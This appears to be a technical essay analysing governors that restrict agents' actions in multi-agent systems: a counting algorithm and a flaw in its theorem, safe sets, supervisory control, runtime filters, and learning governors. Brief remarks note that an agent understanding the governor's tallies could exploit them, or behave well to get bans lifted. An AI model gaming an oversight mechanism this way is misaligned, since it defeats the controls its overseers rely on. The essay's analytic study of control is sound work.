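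The other assumption is that agents choose independently of each other within a time step. Oesterle argues that they communicate only by watching each other act, so a reaction takes at least one step. This assumption lets the algorithm multiply their probabilities. Suppose that when the window is shut and the heating is off, agent 1 opens the window half the time and agent 2 turns on the heating half the time. The algorithm predicts that both will happen in the same step a quarter of the time. If the two agents exchange private messages and always act together, the true figure is half. If they take turns, it is zero. The governor sees every joint action and could tell these three cases apart, but they all produce the same tallies because it counts each agent's actions separately.

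The algorithm also relies on agents continuing to behave as they did before, because it gives old and new observations equal weight. If an agent does nothing on its first hundred visits to a state and turns on the heating on each of the next ten, the estimated probability of heating is still only 10/110, or about 9 percent. An agent that understood the tallies could exploit this delay.

### Testing the theorem by hand

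By Pernpeintner's theorem, if α is at least the table's cost for everyone doing nothing, the algorithm ends with a sum no higher than α and a minimal restriction, meaning that no larger set of allowed actions would also meet the threshold. Pernpeintner adds that when costs are 0 or 1, α is an upper bound on the probability of a violation.

The condition depends on the agents as well as on α. If the window is open with the heating on, and all three agents did nothing on the only previous visit to that state, doing nothing has a cost of 1 in the table. The governor cannot ban doing nothing, so it cannot meet any threshold below 1.

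When the condition holds, the algorithm ends with a sum no higher than α. Each pass bans one action, so with three agents that have five bannable actions each, it makes at most 15 passes. But the sum is not the probability of a violation, and the algorithm may ban more actions than necessary.

A small example shows both problems. Two agents each have four actions: *x*, *y*, *z* and doing nothing. Agent 1 plays *x* 90 percent of the time and otherwise does nothing. Agent 2 plays *y* 30 percent of the time, *z* 30 percent of the time and does nothing the remaining 40 percent. Action *x* is harmless, but *y* and *z* always break the rule. Suppose the governor has estimated all of these probabilities correctly:

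| | Agent 2 plays *y* (violation) | Agent 2 plays *z* (violation) | Agent 2 does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays *x* | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| Agent 1 does nothing | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

The four violation entries add up to 0.60. Action *x* appears in 0.54 of that, and *y* and *z* in 0.30 each. So *x* has the highest cost, although agent 1 never causes a violation, because agent 1 is usually taking *x* when agent 2 causes one.

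In the experiments, Pernpeintner set α to 1.5 divided by the number of joint actions. There are 16 here, so α is about 0.094. The algorithm bans *x* and deletes the top row, which leaves 0.06, so it stops. Agent 1 now always does nothing, while agent 2 behaves as before. The agents still break the rule in 60 percent of steps, more than six times α.

The algorithm is missing a division. Before the ban, the joint actions in the bottom row had a combined probability of 0.10. After the ban, one of them is certain to happen, so their probabilities must be divided by 0.10 to make them add to 1. The probability of a violation is therefore 0.06/0.10 = 0.60. In Pernpeintner's model, an agent whose action is banned picks another, and the other agents' actions go ahead. The undivided sum would be correct if the platform instead cancelled everyone's move whenever any agent attempted a banned action,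 provided that standing still was safe.

If the threshold is lowered to α = 0.02, the algorithm's restriction is not minimal, even by the undivided sum it uses. The algorithm bans *x*, which leaves a sum of 0.06, then *y*, which leaves 0.03, and then *z*, which leaves 0. With *y* and *z* banned, the governor could allow *x* again and the sum would stay at 0.

Oesterle's thesis includes the proof, which the 2021 abstract omits. According to the proof, any action banned earlier had a cost at least as high as that of the last one banned, so restoring it would push the sum back above α. But an action's cost depends on which other actions are still allowed. Action *x* had a cost of 0.54 when the algorithm banned it, but its cost fell to zero once *y* and *z* were also banned.

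This can happen in the smart home too. Suppose the window is shut, the heating is off, and the governor has no counts for the state. Many actions tie for the highest cost, so the result depends on how the program breaks ties. It may ban agent 1 from both the window and the heating, then ban agents 2 and 3 from the window. Since no agent can then open the window, banning agent 1 from the heating was unnecessary. With other tie-breaks, agents 1 and 2 lose both controls and agent 3 loses neither, although the governor has no evidence that the three differ.

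### Repairing the algorithm

The governor should compare α with the probability of a violation after the bans. For a set *R* of allowed joint actions, this is

$$\text{risk}(R) = \frac{\sum_{a \in R} P(a)\, c(\delta(s,a))}{\sum_{a \in R} P(a)}$$

where *P*(*a*) is the estimated probability of the joint action *a* before any bans, and *c* is the cost of the state it leads to. The original algorithm uses only the numerator.

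The division alone is not enough, because the algorithm would still ban *x* first. It also needs a final pass that checks each banned action and restores it if the risk stays within α. In the example, banning *x* leaves the risk at 0.60, so the algorithm also bans *y*, which lowers the risk to 0.03/0.07 = 0.43, and then *z*, which lowers it to 0. The final pass restores *x* because the risk stays at 0. Restoring *y* or *z* would raise the risk to 0.30/0.70 = 0.43, so both stay banned. For both values of α, the governor correctly stops agent 2 from breaking the rule and leaves agent 1 alone.

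Even then, the restriction may not be minimal in the theorem's sense. Suppose two robots carry a pane of glass that breaks if only one of them lifts, and each lifts 99 percent of the time when allowed. If the governor has banned both from lifting, letting only one lift again creates a 99 percent chance of breakage. Letting both lift lowers that chance to 2 × 0.99 × 0.01, or just under 2 percent. A governor with α = 0.02 could allow both, but it would not discover this by restoring one action at a time. The undivided sum avoids this problem because allowing more actions can never reduce it.

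The division also fails if the governor bans everything an agent has ever done in a state, as with agent 1 and the blinds, because the numerator and denominator are then both 0. The counts contain no information about what the agent will do next, so the governor has to assume something. Starting every counter at one amounts to assuming that the agent is equally likely to choose any action it has not yet tried.

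The corrected formula also shows that some thresholds cannot be met. Suppose the window is open with the heating on, and the three agents have no recorded actions in this state. The original algorithm bans all of them from the blinds, the light and the alarm. Its sum is then 1/216, or 0.5 percent, which is below its threshold of 0.7 percent. But each agent still has three actions left, and the house stays in the forbidden state if all three agents do nothing, which has a probability of 1/27, or 3.7 percent, under the algorithm's assumptions. No other set of bans gives a lower probability. A repaired program has to keep the best restriction it has found and report that it missed the threshold.

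According to Oesterle, this chapter of the thesis corresponds to a longer 2021 paper, *Governing Black-Box Agents in Competitive Multi-Agent Systems*, written with Christian Bartelt and Heiner Stuckenschmidt. The chapter mentions in passing that the remaining probabilities form a valid distribution "up to normalization", which is the missing division, but neither its algorithm nor the one in the 2021 abstract performs that division. The chapter also repeats the claim that α bounds the probability of a violation.

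### The cost of looking at every joint action

The algorithm is slow when there are many agents, because its table has an entry for every joint action. With *n* agents and *k* actions each, there are *k*ⁿ entries. Each pass adds up the costs of as many as *nk* single actions, and there can be up to about *nk* passes. The worst-case running time for one time step is therefore proportional to *n*²*k*ⁿ⁺². With the smart home's six actions, this grows as follows:

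| Agents | Joint actions | α in the experiments' formula | *n*²*k*ⁿ⁺² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36 | 0.042 | 5,184 |
| 3 | 216 | 0.0069 | 69,984 |
| 5 | 7,776 | 0.00019 | about 7 million |
| 10 | about 60 million | 0.000000025 | about 218 billion |

A more careful program could reduce the running time by a factor of *k*, though it would still grow exponentially. Each entry belongs to only *n* single actions, so one sweep through the table could update all the costs at once.

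The memory needed grows with the number of states. Three agents in the smart home need 3 × 128 × 6 = 2,304 counters, which a computer can easily store, but each additional on-off variable doubles the number of states. A house with 30 such variables would have more than a billion states.

A shortage of observations is likely to be a problem well before a shortage of memory. The governor learns about each state separately, so observing how an agent uses the heating with the light on doesn't help it predict what the same agent will do with the light off. A large system would spend most of its time in states the governor had never observed, and in those states the governor would treat every action as equally likely.

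Because the governor recomputes its restrictions at every step, agents also have to cope with changing rules. A tenant might find the heating locked one day and available the next, even though the house is in the same state, because of what somebody did in between.

### The smart home experiment

Pernpeintner tested the algorithm in the seven-variable smart home. Oesterle's thesis reports results for two, three and five agents over 100 time steps, with and without a governor. Each curve averages ten runs from random starting states.

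The agents followed randomly generated policies. Deterministic agents always chose the same action in a given state, while stochastic agents drew their action from a fixed set of probabilities for that state.

The governor cut the violation rate substantially from the 25 percent seen without it, for every number of agents and for both kinds of policy. Both the violation rate and the degree of restriction fell over time. Pernpeintner takes this as evidence that the governor was learning to predict the agents and choosing its bans more precisely.

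That is probably part of the explanation, at least for deterministic agents, because one visit to a state is enough to learn what the agent does there. The explanation is less convincing for stochastic agents. Even if the time of day and occupancy never changed, the house would have 32 states, so a run of 100 steps would visit each about three times on average, which is too few to estimate the probabilities of six actions. Some of the fall in restriction must come from the algorithm giving a probability of zero to anything it has not yet seen. The falling violation rate suggests that this effect did not outweigh what the governor learned, but the published curves do not separate the two.

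The method worked without the division because dividing changes nothing when the remaining sum is 0 and the agents still have some recorded actions left, and changes little when the banned actions were rare. If the banned actions made up 10 percent of the total probability, for example, the algorithm understates the risk by only a tenth. The error is large when the governor bans something that agents do often, as in the example with *x*.

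The governor became less effective as the number of agents rose. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that α bounds the probability of a violation, because α was much lower with more agents. With five agents, α was about 0.0002, so they should have broken the rule in at most about one step in 5,000. The bound could not be expected to hold exactly, because the governor's estimates were imperfect and some runs started in forbidden states. But if it had held even roughly, the group of five would have been the best governed.

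Oesterle suggests that with more agents the probabilities are spread over more joint actions, so none stands out as clearly dangerous. This cannot fully explain the result for deterministic agents, because after one visit the algorithm puts all the probability on a single joint action. For them, a likelier explanation is that the algorithm cannot identify which agent is responsible. If that joint action breaks the rule, every action in it has a cost of 1, and banning any of them reduces the sum to 0. Suppose one agent touched the heating and the others did something harmless. If the program breaks ties at random, it picks the right agent half the time with two agents and a fifth of the time with five.

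The experiment also favoured the algorithm. Its agents had fixed policies that depended only on the current state, so they chose independently of each other and their past behaviour predicted their future behaviour fairly well. The design therefore guaranteed the assumptions most likely to fail in a competitive system. Pernpeintner concludes that the approach extends to unknown agents, and in particular to people. But people, unlike these agents, look for ways around a ban and may behave well for a while to get one lifted.

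Pernpeintner also compared the governor only with no governor. Comparing it with a fixed rule that uses no counts would have been a harder test in this house, because everyone knows in advance which switches lead to a forbidden state.

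## What can be guaranteed without predicting the agents?

The counting algorithm bans actions based on predictions of what agents will do, so its results depend on how accurate those predictions are. A governor can avoid relying on predictions by assuming that agents might take any combination of allowed actions. It then allows actions only if it can keep the system out of forbidden states forever, whatever the agents choose. This worst-case approach needs no record of the agents' behaviour, but like Pernpeintner's algorithm, it requires knowledge of the transitions.

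### Working backwards from the forbidden states

Banning steps that lead straight into a forbidden state is not enough. A car ten metres from a wall at motorway speed has not hit anything yet, but it is too late for a ban to help. The governor has to find such positions in advance, and the standard method works backwards:

1. Start with the set of all states that are not forbidden.
2. For each state in the set, look for a restriction under which every allowed joint action leads to a state in the set. If outside events can interfere, this has to hold for each of them too.
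3. Remove every state that has no such restriction.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, because a state that relied on a removed state may now fail. Stop when a round removes nothing.

In symbols, with *S* for all states and *F* for the forbidden ones:

$$K_0 = S \setminus F, \qquad K_{j+1} = \{\, s \in K_j : \text{for some restriction } R,\ \delta(s,a) \in K_j \text{ for every } a \in R \,\}$$

The states that remain form the safe set. From any of them, the governor can always choose a restriction that keeps the system inside the set. From any other state, the agents can cause a violation, by accident or on purpose, whatever the governor bans.

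*Practical Run-Time Norm Enforcement with Bounded Lookahead* (Alechina, Bulling and colleagues, 2015) gives a small example in which repeating the backward step matters. A system can take either of two routes. One passes through two harmless states and then always enters a forbidden one, while the other stays harmless forever. A governor that looks two steps ahead sees nothing wrong with the first route at the start. After one step along that route, it sees that every continuation leads to the forbidden state, so it has none left to allow. Working backwards from the forbidden state avoids this by removing the two states that lead to it, one in each round.

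Once the list of removed and forbidden states has been computed, the governor only has to check whether the next state is on it. Alechina and colleagues prove that this one-step check is always enough when the rule is about which states to avoid. Computing the list takes time proportional to the number of states multiplied by the number of transitions.

### A fixed rule for the smart home

The test is simpler in Pernpeintner's model because no ban can remove the action of doing nothing. A state passes exactly when the system would stay in the set if every agent did nothing. In the smart home, doing nothing leaves the window and the heating as they are, so the first round removes none of the 96 states that are not forbidden, and the computation ends.

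The governor still has to choose a restriction for each state. Only the window and the heating matter:

| Window | Heating | Action the governor bans for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Off | Switching the heating |
| Shut | On | Moving the window |
| Shut | Off | One of the two, so that agents cannot combine them in one step |
| Open | On | None (already forbidden, and no ban can force a way out) |

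In each safe state, every agent loses one action in six, a degree of restriction of about 17 percent. If the house starts in a safe state, it never enters a forbidden one. This holds for two agents or fifty, even if they conspire, because the rule does not depend on what they choose.

Unlike the fixed rule, the counting governor did not eliminate violations. The charts in Oesterle's thesis plot the counting governor's degree of restriction on a scale that ends at 20 percent. The fixed rule therefore takes away a similar amount of freedom, though probably somewhat more than the counting governor did by the end of a run.

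The fixed rule bans even an agent that never touches the heating. A governor that counts agents' actions can discover that such an agent does not need a ban and exempt it, at the risk that the agent changes its habits.

The fixed rule would not have scored exactly zero in Pernpeintner's experiment, because some runs began in forbidden states. If three agents chose among all six actions at random, there would be a 70 percent chance at each step that at least one touched the window or the heating and ended the violation. The rule would then prevent any further violations. Agents with fixed habits might never touch either control, so the initial violation could continue.

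In the smart home, the fixed rule leaves agents five of their six actions, and no strategy can break it. It therefore avoids both of Oesterle's objections to fixed rules, which are that they either restrict agents so heavily that they lose their autonomy or fail to cope with unforeseen strategies. This makes the smart home a poor test of whether a governor needs to learn.

### Safe but cold

The fixed rule leaves the designer to choose what to ban when the window is shut and the heating is off. If the governor always banned the heating in that state, the heating could never come on again once it was off, because the governor also bans it when the window is open. The governor would still fully meet its objective, but the tenants would be left cold. The degree of restriction would still be 17 percent, so it would not reveal the problem. If the governor always banned the window instead, a shut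 window could never open again.

Alternating between the two bans at every step does not solve the problem, because a single agent can defeat it by moving the window at every step. The agent can time its moves so that the window is open whenever the heating's turn comes and shut when that turn has passed. Nobody else can stop this by moving the window too, because duplicate flips count as one.

Turns of two steps solve the problem. A tenant who wants heat waits for the heating's turn and, if the window is open, shuts it in the first step. In the second step, no one may open or shut the window, and the tenant turns on the heating. The tenant can do this in at most five steps from any safe state, whatever the other agents do, although one of them may turn the heating off again afterwards.

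Enforcing a rule that something must eventually happen is harder than enforcing a rule that something must never happen. Alechina and colleagues study "guards", functions that decide which next states to allow, given the history so far. A guard is perfect if it blocks every course of events that breaks the rule and no others. They prove that perfect guards always exist for rules that something must never happen, but not always for rules that something must eventually happen.

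One example is a system that can stay where it is or move on for good, under a rule that it must eventually move. If the governor always lets it stay, it may stay forever. If the governor sets a deadline, this also blocks systems that would have moved a little later. The governor can still enforce such a rule, but only by choosing a deadline that the rule does not contain.

### Events that nobody can forbid

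Control engineers began working on these problems in the 1980s. In *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, Ramadge and Wonham survey the theory they founded, called supervisory control. It describes systems that change when separate events occur, such as a machine finishing a part or breaking down. A supervisor observes the events and can disable some of them, but in the basic theory it cannot make any happen. Like Pernpeintner's governor, it does not need information about why an event occurs.

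The theory divides events into controllable ones, which the supervisor can disable, and uncontrollable ones. Lima (2002), in *Supervisory Control*, gives faults, high-priority events and hardware limits as examples of the second kind. Let *L* be all the sequences of events that the system can produce, and *K* the sequences that the supervisor wants to permit, including all their beginnings. With Σᵤ for the uncontrollable events, a supervisor can achieve *K* only if

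$$K\Sigma_u \cap L \subseteq K$$

This means that if an uncontrollable event can follow a permitted sequence, the result must be permitted too.

A fuller version of the smart home shows how many acceptable states this condition can exclude. Oesterle also considers an objective with two extra rules: whenever the house is empty, the alarm must be on and the lights must be off. The agents control the alarm and the lights, but not whether anyone is at home. Of the 128 states, 60 satisfy all the rules. In 36 of these, someone is at home with the light on or the alarm off. The house could be empty by the next step, so the first round of the backward computation removes all 36.

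In all 24 remaining states, the light is off and the alarm is on. To keep the system in these states, the governor must ban everyone from using either switch, so the light stays off and the alarm stays on even while people are at home. Together with the rule about the window and heating, this ban removes half of each agent's actions.

A governor could be less strict if it could switch off the light itself when the last person left. *Supervision of Discrete-Event Systems*, a textbook chapter on the theory, covers an extension in which supervisors can force events as well as disable them.

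In the basic theory, there is always a single least restrictive supervisor. If two sets of permitted sequences both satisfy the condition, so does their union, because each sequence in the union comes from a set that permits any uncontrollable event that might follow. The union of all the safe sets therefore permits everything that any safe supervisor would.

The smart home has no such best answer. When the window is shut and the heating is off, the governor can safely let everyone move the window or let everyone switch the heating, but not both. With three agents, five sets of bans are safe but would become unsafe if the governor lifted any ban. The governor can ban everyone from the window, ban everyone from the heating, or ban any two of the agents from both. The last option is safe because the remaining agent can take only one action per step.

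This difficulty comes from agents acting at the same time. If they took turns, the governor could leave both controls available and ban one as soon as an agent used the other. A platform that can process requests one by one gets the same guarantee with fewer bans. Shoham and Tennenholtz consider simultaneous action a crucial difference between their work and supervisory control, where the effect of an event does not depend on what another machine does at that moment.

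A supervisor that sees only part of what happens has to impose the same bans in any two situations it cannot tell apart. Suppose the house starts with the window shut and the heating off, and the window sensor is broken. Even if agents take turns, the supervisor cannot leave both controls available, because one agent might open the window unnoticed and another might then turn on the heating. It has to ban one control permanently, and again neither choice is less restrictive than the other. A stricter version of the theory restores a unique answer by letting the supervisor disable only events it can observe. In this house, the supervisor could not ban opening the window, so it would have to ban the heating permanently.

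### Laws that leave agents able to reach their goals

Shoham and Tennenholtz wanted their social laws to do more than prevent collisions. They consider robots on an *n* by *n* grid, where each robot receives destinations at random times. Their simplest law makes every robot move constantly along one winding circuit through all the cells. No robots ever collide, and each one eventually reaches every cell. But the law leaves the robots nothing to decide, and on a 100 by 100 grid, a robot must take 9,999 steps to reach the cell just behind it.

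Their better law requires robots that can see their immediate neighbours. It lays a coarser grid of one-way streets over the original, gives priority at junctions to whichever robot arrives first, and adds rules for movement within each block. Robots still never collide. If the grid has few robots for its size, a trip that would take *n* steps on an empty grid takes at most about three times as long, and the robots can plan their own routes.

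Shoham and Tennenholtz turn this into a general requirement. The designer lists the states that agents might want to reach, called focal states. A law is useful if an agent in any focal state has a legal plan that will reach any other focal state, whatever the other law-abiding agents do. A rule that keeps the heating off forever fails this test if the list includes a warm house. The designer needs this list of possible goals, but does not need to know which agent has which goal. A designer who knows nothing about the agents has to guess the list or make it very broad.

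Finding a useful law is also much harder than computing a safe set. Shoham and Tennenholtz prove that the problem is NP-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check. It is hard because a ban that makes one plan reliable can remove a step that another plan needs. The problem becomes manageable if each state has few possible transitions, the number of focal states is fixed, the required plans are short, and each plan always passes through the same states. Dropping any one of the last three conditions makes the problem NP-complete again.

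Many useful laws are stricter than they need to be. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (2000), in *Choosing social laws for multi-agent systems*, call a useful law minimal if no other useful law permits everything it permits and more. They illustrate this with robots on a circular track. Making all of them move clockwise at every step is safe but leaves them no choice. A minimal law for the same track has two rules:

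- A robot may not stand still if the station directly behind it is occupied.
- A robot may move backwards only if the two stations behind it are free.

With two robots on a track of ten stations, the second robot can be in nine positions relative to the first. In seven of these, the first robot is free to move forwards, move backwards or stand still.

Fitoussi and Tennenholtz describe the rigid clockwise law to show how much of it a designer can drop, though Oesterle cites their paper to support the claim that fixed rules deprive agents of autonomy. A better objection to fixed rules is that it can be hard to find out what to drop. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether lifting even a single ban would leave a law useful. They also give a fast method for the special case where two agents each have a known plan and the law only has to keep both plans workable.

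### Filters that check each action

Backward computation has to consider every state, so it becomes impractical in large systems. In the smart home, only the window and the heating affect the rule, so a designer can work with four combinations instead of 128 states. The number of agents does not matter, because only the set of switches that somebody flips affects the next state.

Where no such simplification exists, a governor can check only the situation it is in. Engineers call a program that does this a runtime filter, or a shield when it protects a system that is still learning. Sheikhi, Mehmood and colleagues, in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Multi-Agent CPS*, describe a filter for groups of robots and aircraft that keeps one tested escape plan ready at all times. It works as follows:

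1. An untrusted controller proposes the next command.
2. A second untrusted controller extends it into a sequence of commands intended to end somewhere safe, for example with all aircraft flying in circles that do not cross.
3. A checking module simulates the sequence. If the system would stay safe with the last command repeated forever, the proposed command goes ahead and the sequence becomes the new escape plan.
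4. If the sequence fails, or the check takes too long, the system follows the old escape plan.

The system is provably safe whatever the two controllers propose, because it starts with a plan that works and the module replaces that plan only with another that works. In a test with 15 aircraft crossing a circle, the neural networks on their own caused a collision. With the filter, all 15 crossed while staying at least 1,500 feet apart, in a manoeuvre resembling a roundabout.

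Sheikhi and colleagues point out that safety alone is trivial to guarantee, because a filter that rejected every proposal would be safe. They therefore prove a second theorem, which gives the conditions under which the filter never interferes. Every proposed command must leave a way to stay safe, the second controller must find a safe sequence whenever one exists, and the checking module must accept every safe sequence.

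The escape plan is a list of commands, and a governor usually cannot command independent agents. It can use such a plan only if bans are enough to carry it out. Bans are enough in the smart home because the governor can ban every action except doing nothing.

Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Control and Learning Using Generalized Action Governor*, instead replace an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. If a controller proposes *u*₁ in state *x*, the filter looks for

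$$\hat{u} = \arg\min_u \ \text{dist}(u_1, u) \quad \text{such that } f(x,u,w) \text{ is in the safe set for every } w \in W$$

Here *f* gives the next state and *W* contains every possible disturbance. The action must also respect any direct limits, such as a motor's maximum power. If no action passes, a backup controller takes over. Fang and colleagues prove that the system then satisfies its constraints at all times, provided the search succeeds at the start. Because the filter comes after the controller, the controller can keep learning without a redesign of the filter. The same formula covers one governed agent among ungoverned ones if *w* stands for the other agents' moves.

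Filtering can preserve more freedom than banning actions in advance. When the window is shut and the heating is off, only 30 of the three agents' 216 joint actions break the rule, but a ban on moving the window removes 91. A filter that checked all three choices before any took effect could allow the other 186 and cancel one agent's action in each of the 30. However, it would sometimes cancel moves that agents had already chosen, and the governor would need a way to decide whose move to cancel.

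Developers are also building filters for language-model agents. *ATC* (2026) describes one that checks each message an agent proposes against its assigned role and an explicit contract. If the message fails, the filter requests a revision and checks again before releasing it. It needs no access to the model's internal workings. But nobody has a transition function for conversations, so such a filter can evaluate the message but not everything that might follow from it, and it offers no guarantee comparable to those for aircraft.

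### When the guarantee fails

A worst-case guarantee depends on the accuracy of the transition model. Sheikhi and colleagues assume an accurate model and defend this by saying that conventional control theory does the same. Fang and colleagues allow for errors, but only within the known set *W*. A larger *W* protects against more errors, but it usually leaves fewer safe states and fewer permitted actions. Some objectives need hardly any model. For example, an exchange can guarantee that no trade takes place outside a price band by rejecting every order outside it.

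The governor must also be able to enforce its bans on everyone. If a guest in the smart home can open the window by hand, the governor has to treat that as an uncontrollable event. Every state with the heating on is then unsafe, because the guest might open the window at any time. The safe set shrinks from 96 states to the 64 in which the heating is off, and nobody may ever turn it on.

If the guest can also switch the heating by hand, the safe set is empty. The first round removes the 64 states in which either the window is open or the heating is on, because the guest could complete the forbidden combination in one step. The second round removes the other 32, because the guest could reach one of those 64 from each of them. No restriction on the other agents can then rule out a violation. The governor can at most make a violation less likely, and to do that it has to predict what the guest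 will do.

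## Can a governor learn what to forbid while the agents adapt?

A governor usually has to use what agents did before a ban to predict what they will do after it, but they may act differently under the new rules. This is probably the strongest objection to governing without knowing agents' preferences. The economist Robert Lucas raised it in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) against the statistical models that governments used to compare economic policies.

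These models consist of people's decision rules, such as how much a firm invests at a given tax rate. Lucas argues that such rules are people's best responses to the conditions they expect, including policy. A new policy therefore changes the rules, and a model fitted to the old ones wrongly predicts the policy's effects.

One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. Economists had estimated its effect as if every tax change were permanent. A permanent credit makes equipment cheaper, so firms want somewhat more of it. A temporary credit also gives them a reason to buy now instead of later. With a cost of capital of 14 percent and depreciation of 15 percent a year, Lucas calculates that switching on a frequent but always short-lived credit has about seven times the effect of switching on a permanent one. For a credit that is absent for five years on average and then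 lasts for one, the ratio is about 4.5.

The same thing can happen in the smart home. Suppose a tenant who can use the heating at any time turns it on in one hour out of five. If the governor starts allowing heating only in every second hour, it would expect from the tenant's record that they will use a fifth of the permitted hours, but a tenant who wants as much warmth as before will use two fifths.

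Lucas could calculate the firms' response because he assumed that they maximise profit. A governor that knew its agents' utilities could similarly calculate their response before changing a rule. If it doesn't know their utilities, it has to try the rule and see what happens.

Lucas accepted that the models forecast well in the short term. Forecasters kept them accurate by giving recent observations more weight, which would also improve Pernpeintner's counts. Take the agent that did nothing on a hundred visits to a state and then turned on the heating on each of the next ten. If each new observation made up a tenth of the estimate, the estimated probability of it doing so again would be about 65 percent instead of 9. The estimate would also be noisier, because it would depend mostly on the last twenty visits or so. But it would give no information about how agents would respond to a ban the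 governor had never tried, however closely it followed their behaviour under the present rules.

### A governor that learns by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, a program takes an action, receives a reward, and gradually shifts towards actions that bring more reward. Oesterle and colleagues apply this method to the governor. Its action is to choose which actions each agent may take, and its reward is the system objective, a number between 0 and 1. From the governor's point of view, the agents are simply part of the environment:

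$$\delta'(s, R) = \delta(s, \pi(\sigma(s), R))$$

Here σ(*s*) is what the agents observe in state *s*, π represents the policies that turn these observations and the restriction *R* into actions, and δ is the ordinary transition function. The governor knows neither π nor δ. It imposes a restriction, sees the next state and its reward, and learns from the combined result, δ′. Unlike the counting algorithm, it need not assume what agents will do instead of a banned action, because it sees the effect and can respond.

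Reinforcement learning works best on stationary problems, in which taking a given action in a given state always leads to each next state with the same probability. Because δ′ contains the agents' policies, it can change even if the laws of nature do not. Suppose the governor locks the window whenever the heating is on. At first, a tenant who wants fresh air does nothing. Later the tenant learns to unlock the window by switching off the heating, so the same restriction in the same state now has a different result.

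Oesterle and colleagues conclude that the problem is stationary if and only if all the agents' policies are fixed. A fixed policy can be random, as long as its probabilities don't change. Strictly speaking, the problem also stays stationary if a policy changes in a way that never affects the next state, for example if an agent starts flipping the blinds when another agent always flips them anyway. An agent that learns by a fixed procedure is predictable in principle, but only to an observer who knows what it has learned so far.

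Some agents may have nearly fixed policies. For example, Oesterle and colleagues expect regulators to certify self-driving cars, which would limit how far the cars' behaviour drifts. With other agents, the governor has to keep learning for as long as the system runs.

### The dining diplomats

Oesterle and colleagues tested their governor on a game they call the dining diplomats' problem. Agents sit in a circle, and each sees only its own card and those of its two neighbours. At every step, each agent plays one of *k* cards. The governor sees the whole circle and wants everyone to play the same card. There were three regimes:

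| Regime | What earns an agent a reward | What earns the governor a reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ungoverned | Matching both neighbours | No governor |
| "Full control" | The whole circle matching | The whole circle matching |
| Governed | Matching both neighbours | The whole circle matching |

The agents were reinforcement learners too, and used the same standard algorithm as the governor. Each regime had ten runs of 5 million steps at each of four sizes. The results show how often the whole circle matched:

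| Size | Agents, cards | Possible states | Ungoverned | "Full control" | Governed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 5, 3 | 243 | Good but imperfect | Almost always | Almost always |
| Small | 10, 5 | About 10 million | Struggled | Often | Often |
| Medium | 15, 7 | About 4.7 × 10¹² | Never | About half as often as governed | Best of the three |
| Large | 20, 10 | 10²⁰ | Never | Never | Above 15 to 20 percent of steps in four of ten runs |

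At the tiny size, the governor in the "full control" regime learned to allow only one card for each observation, a degree of restriction of two thirds. The governor in the governed regime restricted agents slightly less. At the small size, it usually left agents two or three of the five cards, and at the largest size it banned about half of the cards.

Oesterle and colleagues attribute the governed regime's success to its combination of two kinds of knowledge. The governor sees the whole circle but learns only whether everyone matches, while the agents can tell when they agree with their neighbours, though they see little else of the circle. Arithmetic supports this explanation. If 20 agents chose among ten cards at random, they would all match once in 10¹⁹ steps on average, so a learner rewarded only for a full match would almost certainly never see one. Each agent, however, would match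 both neighbours once in 100 steps. Bans can make full matches more likely. If a governor happened to leave 15 agents the same two cards, random choices would produce a full match once in 16,384 steps, compared with once in about 680 billion with all seven cards. This may be why "full control" still had some success at the medium size.

However, "full control" is a misleading name. The governors in both regimes had the same powers, including the freedom to allow several cards, and they ended up restricting the agents about equally. Only the agents' rewards differed, so the experiment mainly compares two ways of rewarding agents, and a real governor cannot choose how agents are rewarded. Actual full control would be trivial in this game, because a governor that allowed only the first card would make a circle of any size match at every step.

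The agents and the governor also wanted nearly the same thing. Every agent is satisfied, matching both neighbours, exactly when all the cards in the circle are the same. No agent had a reason to look for a way around the bans. Oesterle and colleagues acknowledge that the goals were strongly correlated and leave conflicting goals to future work.

It is also unclear how much the governor learned at the largest size. It started by banning about half the cards at random and ended up banning roughly the same share. It may have learned which half to ban, but a fixed ban on the same five cards for everyone would also have made agreement easier, and the experiment did not include this comparison.

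This governor gives agents with the same observation the same choices, which suits the game. But drivers who need to spread out over several roads have to take different actions, and a ban that applies to all of them cannot assign them different roads. For such cases, Oesterle suggests random restrictions, such as opening a motorway entrance to each arriving car with a probability of 30 percent.

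### A penalty for restricting too much

The governor in this experiment had no incentive to leave agents any freedom. Oesterle and colleagues tried to add one by subtracting from its reward a penalty proportional to the degree of restriction. The governor quickly dropped nearly all its restrictions, and in some runs it later found better ones. But many runs never produced a full match, even at small sizes, and the average result was much worse even without counting the penalty.

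The likely reason is that the penalty applies at every step, while matches are rare. If the penalty is 0.1 times the degree of restriction, a governor that lifts a ban on half the cards immediately gains 0.05 per step. With random choices at the small size, a full match comes once in about 2 million steps, so the governor learns to avoid restrictions long before it finds out what they can achieve. The governor might do better if the penalty started only after it had found restrictions that worked.

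### Learning before the first intervention

A governor may need fewer trials if it first learns from a system in which nobody intervenes. Kramár, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Should I tear down this wall?*, tested this in two simulated games in which five players collect apples. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody cleans a polluted water supply. In Harvest, they grow back only near other apples, so greedy players can strip a field for good. The method works as follows:

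1. Record about 200,000 episodes of each game without any intervention.
2. Train a neural network to predict each player's future rewards from the current state of the game.
3. During a new game, edit a copy of the state, for example by removing a wall.
4. Ask the network to predict the players' rewards from the edited state, and repeat this for every possible change.
5. Make the change with the best predicted result for the group.

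This can work because the network has learned what usually follows from each state. If the future depends only on the current state, it doesn't matter whether the players or the governor produced that state. But an intervention may create a state unlike any on record.

Kramár and colleagues compared the method with a benchmark that tried each change four times in a perfect simulator. On a scale where 0 percent means doing no better than a random choice and 100 percent means matching the benchmark, the method averaged 56 percent across 11 tasks. In Harvest, one type of network raised the group's total reward by 44 points, from a base of about 585, by choosing which walls to remove. The benchmark raised it by 38. But when the same network had to choose which walls to add, it raised the total by only 13 points, compared with 71 for the benchmark.

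This difference probably arose because some of the recorded maps had rooms with missing walls, but none had free-standing walls like those the governor could add. This suggests that past records are most useful to a governor of independent agents when the rules have already varied, for example from one district to another.

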